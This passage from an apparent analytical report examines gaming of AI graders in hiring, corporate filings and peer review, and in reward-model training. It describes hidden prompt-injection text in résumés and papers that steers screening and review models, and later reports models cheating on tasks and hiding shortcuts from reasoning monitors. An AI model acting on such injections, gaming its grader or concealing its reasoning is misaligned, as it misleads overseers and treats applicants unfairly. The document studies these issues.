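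Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, came closer to testing an AI grader. They advertised three kinds of technology job in 2024 and had a commercial AI tool and professional recruiters score the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, they looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores predicted whether applicants had found work, and how senior it was, at least twice as well as the recruiters' scores. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, depended heavily on the answer to the first question and were bunched together.

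| Experiment | Interviewer | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | AI or human | Human recruiters | 17% more of the AI-interviewed applicants in the job after 30 days |
| Avery and colleagues | Mostly recorded answers with no interviewer | AI and human recruiters, separately | AI scores at least twice as predictive of employment a year later |
| Aka and colleagues | AI | AI, with human recruiters choosing whom to shortlist | 46% of those shortlisted with the AI's report passed a final human interview, against 29% without it |

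All three results favor AI, but none of the outcomes in the last column measures the quality of someone's work. Most Fortune 100 companies use the tool that Avery and colleagues tested, so some applicants may have found jobs by doing well with the same software elsewhere, which would make a knack for pleasing AI graders look like employability. The experiment by Aka and colleagues avoids that problem because the final interviewer didn't know who had been shortlisted with the AI's help. But the comparison covers only 140 finalists, and two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer.

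These results suggest that applicants' tailoring has not made AI interviews worthless. Tailoring could still make scores somewhat less accurate at predicting success, and this effect may have grown since 2024 as AI tools for applicants have improved.

Many applicants drop out when asked to do an AI interview. Avery and colleagues found that requiring a recorded interview cut the share of applicants who continued by 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview, although the live group had only 94 people. Women were less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. In a separate survey experiment, people thought the recorded format was less fair and expected more competition. When Aka and colleagues added an AI interview to a normal hiring process, 75% of the invited applicants did not complete it.

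By contrast, Chicago Booth reports that 80% of the customer service applicants who could choose their interviewer chose the AI. The AI was available at any hour, and these applicants were going to be interviewed either way. The technology applicants had to record answers with nobody responding, so they may have been reluctant because of the format or the extra work. In either case, the employer has scores only for the people who stayed.

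### Hidden text in résumés

Some applicants hide text in their résumés that is addressed to the screening software. Researchers have done the same in papers sent for review. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, looked for such text in 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting company hireEZ and found it in about 1%. The share rose noticeably in 2024 and has since dipped slightly, but the number of cases keeps growing because people send more résumés. HireEZ has built the study's detectors into its own systems. The study doesn't show how many of these applicants got an interview.

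*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding text aimed at the screening software raises a résumé's ranking. Two language models ranked ten invented résumés for a technical support job. When the résumés were equally good and only one contained such text, it rose by about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2, from the middle of the list to near the top. With GPT-4o-mini, it rose by between 0.6 and 2.4 places. The gain shrank as more résumés contained the text, and was close to zero once about 80% of them did.

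The text usually mattered less when half the applicants had ten years of experience and the other half had five, but it could still put a less experienced applicant ahead of a more experienced one.

Part of the decline is arithmetic, because only one applicant can rank first. Suppose software always ranks résumés with the text above those without it, and orders each group at random. If none of ten equal applicants used the text, each would have an average rank of 5.5.

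| Applicants using the text, out of 10 | Average places gained by each user | Average places lost by everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | n/a |

As more applicants use the text, they lose the places they gained by using it, but they still rank above the remaining honest applicants. When nine of ten applicants use it, the honest one always ranks last and could gain 4.5 places on average by joining them, as much as the first user gained. Everyone could end up using the text and be no better off than if nobody did, but unwilling to stop because anyone who stopped alone would rank last.

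A language model might instead stop responding to the text once it is common. Honest applicants would then lose nothing, and the practice would probably fade. Baxi and colleagues did not study the effect on applicants without the text, so their results don't show which would happen.

An applicant who moves up a shortlist pushes someone else down, whereas using a template to pass an exam with a fixed pass mark, such as the Pearson test, doesn't directly lower anyone else's score. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a typical pool of 100 has about one, and the experiment found the largest gains in that situation. An employer whose software doesn't screen for hidden text could therefore interview the wrong person without seeing anything unusual in its average scores.

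## Company reports and research papers written for machine readers

Investors and scientific reviewers increasingly have software read for them. A fund may run a company's annual report through a program that counts negative words, and a reviewer may ask a chatbot to assess a research paper. So some companies and scientists now write for the software as well as for people.

### Counting the machine readers

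The main evidence on companies comes from *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which studied the annual and quarterly reports that American public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC published records of who downloaded each report up to June 2017. The researchers counted an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the reports of more than 50 companies in a day or belonged to a known web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads rose from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads.

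A download doesn't prove that software analyzed the text. But half of the ten investment firms with the most machine downloads were hedge funds known for algorithmic trading, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. The first profitable trade after a filing also came 13 to 22 seconds earlier for each standard deviation increase in machine downloads of a company's filings.

Cao and colleagues estimated how many machine readers a company could expect for a new report by averaging the machine downloads of its reports over the previous four quarters. Companies with more expected machine readers filed reports that software could process more easily, for example because it could separate the tables from the text. One standard deviation more machine downloads went with 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations more of this readability, while other downloads made no difference. Making tables easier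 to separate from the text probably helps investors and harms nobody.

### Two lists of negative words

Changes in wording are more worrying. Investors and researchers often measure a report's tone by the share of its words that appear on a list of negative words. For years they used a general-purpose list from Harvard. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list made for financial documents, after finding that almost three quarters of the negative words on the Harvard list, such as "liability", aren't usually negative in finance. Their list became the leading one for software that scores financial text. These scores come from counting words rather than from a trained model, so a company can look up which words to avoid.

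Cao and colleagues used the new list to compare companies' wording before and after 2011. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have started to avoid the newly listed words, but not the words on the Harvard list. If they had better news, or wanted to sound more cheerful to everyone, they should have used both kinds of word less.

Only the words on the new list became rarer. After 2011, an increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads was associated with a further drop of 0.09 to 0.11 listed words per 100, from an average of 1.63. In a 40,000-word report, that is about 40 fewer negative words out of roughly 650. Use of words on the older Harvard list didn't fall, and in one version of the analysis it rose slightly, perhaps because writers were replacing newly listed words with synonyms from the older list. Before 2011, the difference between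 the two counts had changed in much the same way in the third of reports with the most machine readers as in the third with the fewest.

Across all companies, "restatement", "declined" and "misstatement" were among the words whose use fell most in percentage terms. Companies may have had fewer such events to report as they recovered from the financial crisis. But the main result held when the researchers accounted for restatements, restructurings and forced changes of chief executive.

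A few accounts also describe companies doing this deliberately. Quartz's *a 2011 finance dictionary is reshaping the words companies use* repeats a trade magazine editor's recollection of a Canadian insurance company that checked its language with IBM's Watson software. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid words that algorithms might pick up, although his own firm uses AI to trade.

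### Other explanations, and what happened to the score

Machine readers weren't assigned to companies at random. Large, heavily traded companies attract more of them, and they may also employ communications staff who follow research on tone and use it to please human analysts. The new list's publication date is also a slightly imprecise cutoff, because a draft had been public since 2009. But companies about to raise money, which had more to gain from a good impression, cut the listed words more than others, and companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less. This suggests managers were weighing the benefits of softer wording against its risks.

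Swapping a listed word for an unlisted synonym is gaming, because it improves the measured tone without improving the company's prospects. Cao and colleagues found that the count of listed words also became worse at predicting stock returns after 2011. Goodhart's law predicts such a decline, but ordinary trading could also have caused it, since a published predictor of returns usually weakens once investors start to use it. The study can't show how much of the decline came from companies changing their words, or whether any investor was misled.

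### Cheerful voices on earnings calls

Some investors also use software to analyze executives' voices, as some employers do with call-center workers. Cao and colleagues ran 43,462 recordings of calls with investors, from 2010 to 2016, through a program that rates how positive and how excited a voice sounds. When machine downloads of a company's reports were one standard deviation higher, its executives' voices tended to be 0.28 standard deviations more positive. The link with excitement was much weaker. Accounting for whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts barely changed the result for positivity.

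This evidence is weaker than the evidence on wording. Investors became interested in voice software around 2008, and the recordings include no earlier period for comparison. The study also had no count of machine listeners and relied on the assumption that companies whose reports draw machine readers also draw machine listeners to their calls. Human analysts respond to an executive's tone of voice too, so a cheerful executive may be performing for them rather than for machines.

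### Companies and language models

Replacing a word with a synonym should work less well on software that takes account of whole sentences. Google released an early language model of this kind, BERT, in 2018. Cao and colleagues used a version of BERT trained on financial text to compare companies' annual reports from before and after that year. After the release, companies with more shareholders that had hired AI staff cut their share of negative sentences more than other companies did. But the data end in 2019, only one year after the release. And the financial version of BERT comes from a 2020 paper, so companies probably couldn't have tested their drafts on it.

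There seems to be no published study of whether companies have changed their reports for the chatbots that investors now use, but recent papers address related questions. Cao and Chen (2025), in *Corporate Disclosure in the Age of AI*, warn that AI tools can infer a company's strategy from job postings and earnings calls, which could lead companies to disclose less rather than sound more cheerful. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) examines whether a fact that a language model can find in a filing affects its judgment of the company. If such facts often have no effect, a company might try to present bad news in a form that the model can find but will give little weight, though nobody has shown that any company does this.

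### How much of peer review AI does

Scientists depend on peer review, in which other researchers advise a journal or conference on whether to accept a paper. The best evidence on AI's role comes from computer science, where conferences are a main place to publish but have too few reviewers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers in 2026, almost four times as many as in 2023.

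Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, analyzed all 75,800 reviews from another large conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). A detector had labeled 21% of them as AI-generated. Papers with AI reviews usually have human ones too, and people make the final decision. The average human score was higher for an accepted paper than for a rejected one about 82% of the time, while the average AI score was higher 71% of the time. This doesn't prove that the AI reviews were less accurate, because the people deciding may have ignored reviews that looked machine-written.

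Conferences have adopted very different rules:

| Conference | Use of AI in reviewing |
|---|---|
| ICML 2025 | Banned |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Banned for the main reviewing tasks |
| AAAI 2026 | The conference supplied AI reviews alongside the human ones |
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed if reviewers disclose it and take responsibility for the result |
| ICML 2026 | Banned for some reviewers; others could use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge |

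Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the two ICML rules in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* by randomly assigning some papers and reviewers to one or the other. Paper scores and acceptance rates were almost identical under both rules, and reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the rule that allowed AI.

But many reviewers broke the rules. In a survey of 1,486 people involved in the reviewing, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. A detector classed only 52% of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37% under the looser rule. The experiment therefore compares two groups that both used AI, and it can't show what happens to scores when AI does the judging.

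### Hidden instructions, and a trap for reviewers

When a reviewer gives a paper to a chatbot, text in the paper can influence the review. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, as some job applicants do in résumés. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Authors often made the text white or too small to see. Some asked only for a favorable review, while others gave a detailed framework for the assessment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that such text has raised ratings in tests of several AI review systems, though some models resist it much better than others.

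One defense of the practice was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Teachers set such traps for students. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* rejects the defense because the instructions consistently served the authors' interests. A trap must make the AI leave a recognizable mark in the review. Praise is a poor mark because human reviewers also praise papers, and the praise helps the author if nobody notices the instructions.

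The organizers of ICML 2026 hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling an AI to include two particular phrases in its review, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). The instruction was meant to catch AI-written reviews and didn't favor anyone. The organizers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was below one in ten billion. A review that contained both was almost certainly written by an AI, and a person also checked each flagged review.

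The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers were among those caught. Many more reviewers probably broke the ban, because news of the trap was public for almost the whole review period and it mainly caught people who pasted an AI's answer without editing it.

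Under the rules in Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues' *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference may reject every paper by anyone who co-wrote a paper with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, even if they didn't know about the instructions. In November 2026, Retraction Watch reported that a publisher had retracted a biomechanics paper after a hidden instruction to AI reviewers was found in it. The same report describes a preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, which a researcher found by searching the file for a word that often begins such instructions. The journal version doesn't contain the hidden text.

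### Revising a paper for an AI reviewer

Authors can also raise an AI reviewer's score without hiding anything or breaking a rule, since conferences generally let them polish their writing with AI. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 ICLR papers, using each paper's source file and an AI review of it, with no human help or new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten papers 0.45 points higher on average. The original papers had averaged 6.1 from one AI reviewer and 7.3 from another, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. The rewriting also made the papers more alike.

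Rewriting a paper doesn't always raise its score from an AI reviewer. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) tested 4,080 rewrites of 120 papers and found that the effect depended on the reviewer and on what the rewrite changed. Papers with low initial scores tended to gain, while those with high initial scores tended to lose. Part of that pattern may be chance, because a paper that was lucky the first time will usually score lower the second time.

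On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform with AI reviewers, real authors updated about 19% of submissions after AI reviews during a short conference period, and the revised versions generally got higher AI scores. The platform's developers treat the higher scores as a sign of improved quality. But AI reviewers supplied both the advice and the scores, so the authors may only have learned what earns high scores from those reviewers.

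The evidence of improvement is better for a tool that gives authors feedback before they submit. Google's Paper Assistant Tool commented on about 4,500 papers before the ICML 2026 deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports 869 survey responses from authors. Among those whose papers contained experiments, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new ones. Among those with theoretical results, 35.4% said it had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Repairing a proof improves a paper whoever reviews it. However, the tool's makers and the conference's chairs collected these self-reports, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to answer.

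An AI can also point out problems before human reviewers do. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) examined 20 computer architecture papers and found that AI reviews covered a significant fraction of the issues that human reviewers raised. The AI reviews also raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned, and fixing all of these might improve the paper or waste the author's time.

Researchers have tested AI feedback more rigorously on peer reviews than on papers. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes an AI tool at ICLR 2025 that gave reviewers private feedback when their comments were vague or unprofessional in tone, or when they seemed to have misunderstood the paper. Kim and colleagues summarize a randomized study of more than 20,000 reviews, in which 27% of the reviewers who got this feedback revised their reviews. Evaluators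 who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised reviews more informative. A similar test for papers would give AI feedback to a random half of authors and have human experts judge every paper without knowing who had received it.

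## What the cases share, where they differ, and how they compare with AI models trained on scores

Some authors improved their papers by repairing a proof after AI feedback, but job applicants who hid instructions in their résumés did not improve anything. Comparing the main cases may show why these outcomes differed. Edgenuity and the word counts of company reports used fixed rules for scoring, while people scored the content moderators.

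| What the grader scores | What people know of the criteria | When they see a score | What is at stake | What gaming costs | What happened to the quality, or to the score's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis line calls | Everything | At once, in public | Reputation | No known way to do it | No clear change in total errors, more wrong "in" calls |
| GRE and TOEFL essays | A general description and coaches' advice | After the exam, or sooner on practice sites | University admission | Memorizing stock passages | Not measured |
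| Edgenuity homework | Keyword matching, easy to guess | At once | A school mark | Typing a list of words | No learning, by one mother's account |
| Pearson (PTE) essays and speech | Published criteria, secret engine | Usually within two days | A visa or university place | Memorizing a free template | Not measured |
| Whether a student wrote the work | Rumors about style | At once with a checker, otherwise often never | A misconduct case | Rewriting software or plainer words | Duller prose, in a few reports |
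| Call-center conversations | A few keywords, or nothing | Regularly | Up to 40% of variable pay | A few extra words | Not measured |
| Moderators' decisions | Written rules and auditors' habits | Weekly | The job | Guessing the auditor's answer, or arguing | Not measured |
| Community Notes ratings | Ratings should match the verdict | After the verdict | The right to write notes | Avoiding disputed notes | Fewer raters from the minority side |
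| Applicants' self-descriptions | Almost nothing | Usually never | A job | Changing a few answers | Probably less accurate scores |
| Résumés with hidden text | Very little | Usually never | An interview | One line of text | In tests, weaker applicants could outrank stronger ones |
| Tone of company reports | The published word list | Whenever they count the words | Investors' opinion | Swapping synonyms | The count predicted returns less well |
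| Research papers | What a chatbot reviewer tends to praise | At once | Publication | One automated rewrite | Same research after a rewrite, but some real repairs after feedback |

In four of the twelve cases, nobody seems to have measured the intended quality, and two more rest on a few people's accounts. The evidence that people changed their behavior is therefore much stronger than the evidence that their work got worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a score higher doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Most of the documented tricks seem to fit the weak form. A pupil who lists keywords under a history answer learns nothing from it, but loses only the chance to learn. Harm is more likely where people gave up something useful because of the score, as when moderators skipped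 wellness sessions or an AI trainer avoided reading tasks because they lowered a productivity score.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law fits each case

The adversarial variant covers the most cases, because people often know or suspect what the grader counts and supply it on purpose. Examples include the Edgenuity keyword list, the Pearson templates, the memorized GRE passages, the hidden text in résumés and papers, companies' use of synonyms for negative words, and the tools that disguise a chatbot's essay. Moderators also fit this variant when they knowingly repeat an auditor's mistake.

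Several of the same tricks are also causal failures, because they produce a sign of quality without producing the quality. Getting a customer to say "great" doesn't satisfy them, and memorizing a paragraph full of varied linking words doesn't make anyone a good writer, even though satisfied customers and good writers do use those words. Causal failures also include people who don't mean to deceive, such as the honest pupil who deleted "devoid", or an author who accepts an AI reviewer's advice on style and believes it makes the paper better. Job applicants who call themselves analytical also change their answers without changing the trait, but their case is stranger because the software may not reward the trait anyway.

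BABEL's nonsense essays are the clearest example of extremal failure, because they used rare words far more than any student does. AI-written essays are probably another example, because they have an unusual mix of polish and weak reasoning.

Regressional failure affects every noisy score. A moderator who scores 98% on 55 audited decisions has probably had some luck, and so has the applicant at the top of a shortlist. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because an owner who knows roughly how noisy a score is can discount the highest ones. This correction doesn't help against extremal failure, which tends to come with little warning.

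Community Notes is closest to the cobra effect, in which an evaluator's reward creates the problem. It doesn't fit exactly, because the raters help produce the verdict that X then scores them against. The tennis case fits none of the variants, because Hawk-Eye gives umpires no proxy to exploit.

### What predicts gaming

The best predictor of gaming in the table is how much effort it takes compared with honest work. A 12-year-old and his mother beat Edgenuity within days, although only a homework mark depended on it, because typing a list of words is much quicker than learning history. For many migrants, memorizing a 225-word template must be less work than reaching the required level of English. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem leads to the same conclusion. Follow-up questions in a job interview help because they make gaming take more effort.

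Knowing the criteria seems to affect whether gaming works more than whether people try it. Companies could look up the negative words on the new list, and those were the words that became rarer. People taking the Pearson test couldn't see how the engine scored them, yet some spoke like robots because a coach had told them to. Job applicants know the least about the criteria and still tailor their answers. Quick scores probably also help gaming work, because they show people which tricks fail.

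People will pay for help when the stakes are high, so tutors, paid courses and practice sites have grown up around exams and job interviews. A coach can spend weeks studying a grader that each client faces once or twice. But people also pay for help with honest study, so high stakes alone don't predict whether they will choose that or try to game the grader.

The effort needed to game a grader leaves much of people's behavior unexplained. An applicant can add hidden text in one line, yet only about 1% of the résumés in hireEZ's records contained any. Some applicants won't have heard of the trick, and others will fear getting caught or think it dishonest. Twelve cases are also too few to separate causes that tend to occur together. Reporters are more likely to write about a boy who gets full marks for a list of words than one who gets them by studying, so the table probably makes gaming look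 more common than it is.

### Are AI graders worse than human ones?

The strongest reason to think so is that a single AI grader has the same weaknesses everywhere it is used. Suppose one in five human examiners gives an extra point for a stock phrase and the rest give nothing, so the phrase adds 0.2 points on average. If students' scores vary by about a point for other reasons, a coach would need roughly 400 students who use the phrase and 400 who don't to detect the effect reliably. If an AI grader adds the full point every time, about 16 of each are enough. Different AI graders have different weaknesses, though. In the résumé experiment, hidden text helped an applicant much more with one language model than with the other.

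A coach with access to the engine can test tricks quickly and cheaply without students. The grading costs Almog and colleagues report work out at about 52 cents per caption for each graduate student and 0.3 cents for GPT-4o. Marking 100 versions of a caption would cost $52 and take a student more than an hour, while the software would cost 28 cents. Few human examiners would put up with re-marking a caption every time the writer changed a word. The software would do it, and its marks would be fairly consistent, so the writer could see how each change affected the mark.

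AI graders can also score all of a person's work, which catches more misconduct and makes scores depend less on luck. But if the measure is poor, a call-center agent whose every call is scored has no unscored time to spend on a confused caller. A company could create the same problem by paying people to listen to every call, but hardly any company would.

Finally, people may feel less pressure to behave well in front of a machine. The caption writers pasted more text when they expected ChatGPT to judge them, although a few people did most of the pasting. Almog and colleagues also cite earlier research in which the presence of people deterred dishonesty.

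Human graders have many of the same faults. The graduate students who graded the captions rewarded extra length more strongly than ChatGPT did. Teachers were coaching students in formulaic essays for human readers by 1983, and Pearson's human raters often gave new templates the benefit of the doubt. People also have weaknesses that software lacks. A supervisor can bear a grudge, a recruiter's marks can vary with the time of day, and moderators in Phoenix lobbied their auditors and sometimes tried to intimidate them. But human readers at Brooklyn College noticed when essay after essay used the same connecting words, which a program that scores each essay separately would need an added check to detect.

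Experiments that vary only the judge have found modest differences. Goergen and colleagues found that people tailor their self-descriptions for human assessors too, though less than for an AI, and overall quality did not clearly fall in the caption experiment. This evidence does not establish that AI graders are worse in general. It is more plausible that AI makes tricks easier to find and more profitable to share. That would make AI graders most vulnerable where one engine scores many people, anyone can practice on it, and the stakes are high enough to support a coaching industry. The Pearson test and e-rater come close to that description. An AI grader may well be harder to game than a tired, biased or approachable human.

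### Models trained against a learned grader

Language models also change in response to scores, and researchers can study this under much more controlled conditions than in an exam. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The reward model is an AI grader that, like Page's essay grader of the 1960s, learns to predict human judgments of existing work.

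In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens when this training goes too far. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller graders on its preferences. They then either selected the answers that a small grader scored highest or trained a model to produce answers that it scored highly, and checked the results with the large reward model. Both scores rose at first, but beyond a certain point the small grader's score kept rising while the large one's fell.

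The simplest method they tried was to generate n answers and keep the one the small grader scored highest. The gain in true quality, as judged by the large model, followed the formula

d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, α is how much selection helps at the start, and β is how quickly the grader's mistakes cancel that benefit. Quality peaks when d equals α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully with 60,000. The table applies it to an imaginary grader for which quality peaks at 100 answers.

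| Answers to choose from | True gain, as a share of the largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 57% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 60,000 | 56% |

An answer chosen from 60,000 is no better than one chosen from three, although the grader scores it much higher. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which heavy selection produces answers unlike any the grader learned from. The decline was smaller with larger graders, but the size of the language model being trained made little difference to the gap between the two scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar curve in training methods that use no separate reward model, and its smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

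These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, which Gao and colleagues thought too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. By 2026, models were no longer too weak to do this. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training. A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and the other learned that it rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

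A version from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Goergen and colleagues similarly had applicants question their assumptions about AI, and the applicants' self-descriptions changed too. *Why do models task game* reports that gaming by another model, DeepSeek v4 Pro, also depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success.

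Training that acts on a model's written reasoning can hide gaming. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which the grader could see the model's reasoning and training acted on it directly. Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61% rarer, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the shortcuts themselves also became 26% more common, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention them less. A fall in the number of essays Pearson flags is similarly hard to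 interpret.

Current models differ widely in how often they game a task. The security company Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded how often each one cheated. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Heavy training on scores evidently doesn't always lead to frequent cheating. However, some of the rates might be low because the models recognized that they were being tested, as Højmark and colleagues saw models do in other evaluations.

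### Where the comparison with people fails

People make far fewer attempts than models do in training. A student who writes three drafts and hands in the one with the best practice score is in a situation like the first row of the table above, where more selection would still improve the work. A model can make enough attempts to find mistakes in a grader that no student would find alone.

Coaches partly close this gap. A Pearson template becomes popular after many test takers have tried different ones and shared those that seemed to work, so a student who copies it from social media benefits from strangers' attempts. People can also reason about how a grader works instead of trying things at random, as Dana Simmons did with Edgenuity.

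People often act on mistaken beliefs about what the AI rewards and have little chance to correct them. A test taker who puts on a British accent gets a score but no explanation of how the accent affected it. A rejected job applicant doesn't even get a score, and may keep sounding analytical for software that would have rewarded warmth. Models also make such mistakes, but Højmark and colleagues note that further training typically reduces them.

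Many people also care about the work itself, or about the people it serves. The food-bank volunteers who thought food shortages deserved high priority spent about as long on their messages for an AI as for a human. Authors told Google that they had spent hours fixing proofs, whose errors the reviewers might have missed. When checks seemed to have stopped at one of the fundraising call centers, most of the workers surveyed showed no increase in suspicious calls, although inventing pledges would have paid them more.

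## What reduces gaming: secrecy, updates, human review and lower stakes

The owner of an AI grader can't count on everyone being as honest as most of those fundraisers. Owners can hide the scoring rule, update it, demand less of people or have humans check the results. Researchers have also designed scoring rules that anticipate gaming. All of these remedies have drawbacks, and much of the evidence for them comes from theory or from simpler rules than an AI grader uses.

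### Hiding the weights

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the case for secrecy to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every part of a subject if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. The paper's model builds on Holmstrom and Milgrom's. A worker has two tasks, the employer wants a balance of both, and only the worker knows which one is easier. If the employer publishes the weight given to each task, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. So the employer draws up two sets of weights, each favoring a different task, and picks one at random without telling the worker which. A worker who dislikes risk will then put some effort into both tasks.

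Suppose a student has ten hours to practice for an essay exam. Each hour adds 1.1 points to the grammar mark or 1 point to the argument mark. The table shows the student's total when the two marks have published equal weights, and when grammar secretly counts for either 80% or 20%.

| How the student spends ten hours | Published weights, 50% each | Secret weights, grammar counts 80% | Secret weights, grammar counts 20% |
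|---|---|---|---|
| All on grammar | 5.5 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Half on each | 5.25 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The student does best by ignoring argument when the weights are published. But if the weights are secret, a student who needs 5 points to pass will practice both grammar and argument, because practicing only grammar would mean failing half the time.

Keeping the weights secret makes results depend more on luck. A student who practices only grammar gets 8.8 or 2.2 for the same work, depending on the weights, and employees may want higher pay to accept that uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues show that publishing the weights is better if workers don't mind risk much, if they have no inside knowledge of which task is easier, or if the employer has little need for balance between tasks.

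Their argument also assumes that workers know what both tasks are, and that the employer wants both done. Many call-center agents don't know what the software counts, so they can't spread their effort across those things. Pannini and Benassi report that some workers saw unexplained drops in their scores and couldn't tell how to fix them. Hiding the weights may stop a student from neglecting argument, but hiding which words the software rewards doesn't direct an agent toward better service.

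People also guess at secret rules, as job applicants do when they play up their analytical side. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows mathematically that when an owner designs a secret rule on the assumption that people know it, small differences between the real rule and people's idea of it can greatly increase the rule's errors.

Some people work out the rule even when it is secret. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) quotes a Bloomberg story about a company that based its loan decisions on applicants' phone use. A fraudster spent months using 30 SIM cards to study its decisions, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

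### Rules that allow for gaming

Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules for people who will respond to them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) models this as a game. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant sees the rule and changes their features if being accepted is worth making the change. The Jury therefore needs the rule that is most accurate after people respond, even if it fits past data badly.

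For example, suppose people with a true score of 60 or more deserve to pass an exam, and a template can add up to 10 points before it becomes more trouble than a pass is worth. With a pass mark of 60, everyone from 50 up can pass. Raising the mark to 70 keeps out those below 60, but people between 60 and 70 now have to learn the template to pass. The higher mark also works only if everyone can game equally well. If a tutor can add 20 points for those who can pay, someone with a true score of 50 and a tutor passes, while someone with 69 and no tutor fails.

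*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that finding the best possible rule is computationally intractable in general, though Hardt and colleagues show how to get close to it under some assumptions about how hard gaming is. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes a case in which random noise in the features removes the incentive to game, because a small change no longer guarantees a pass. But noise also makes honest people's results less reliable.

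Björkegren and colleagues ran what they believe is the first field test of a rule designed this way. 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed an app that recorded their phone use, such as when they called or texted. The app imitated those, popular in Kenya, that lend money based on phone use. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to traits it predicted from their phone use, such as income or intelligence.

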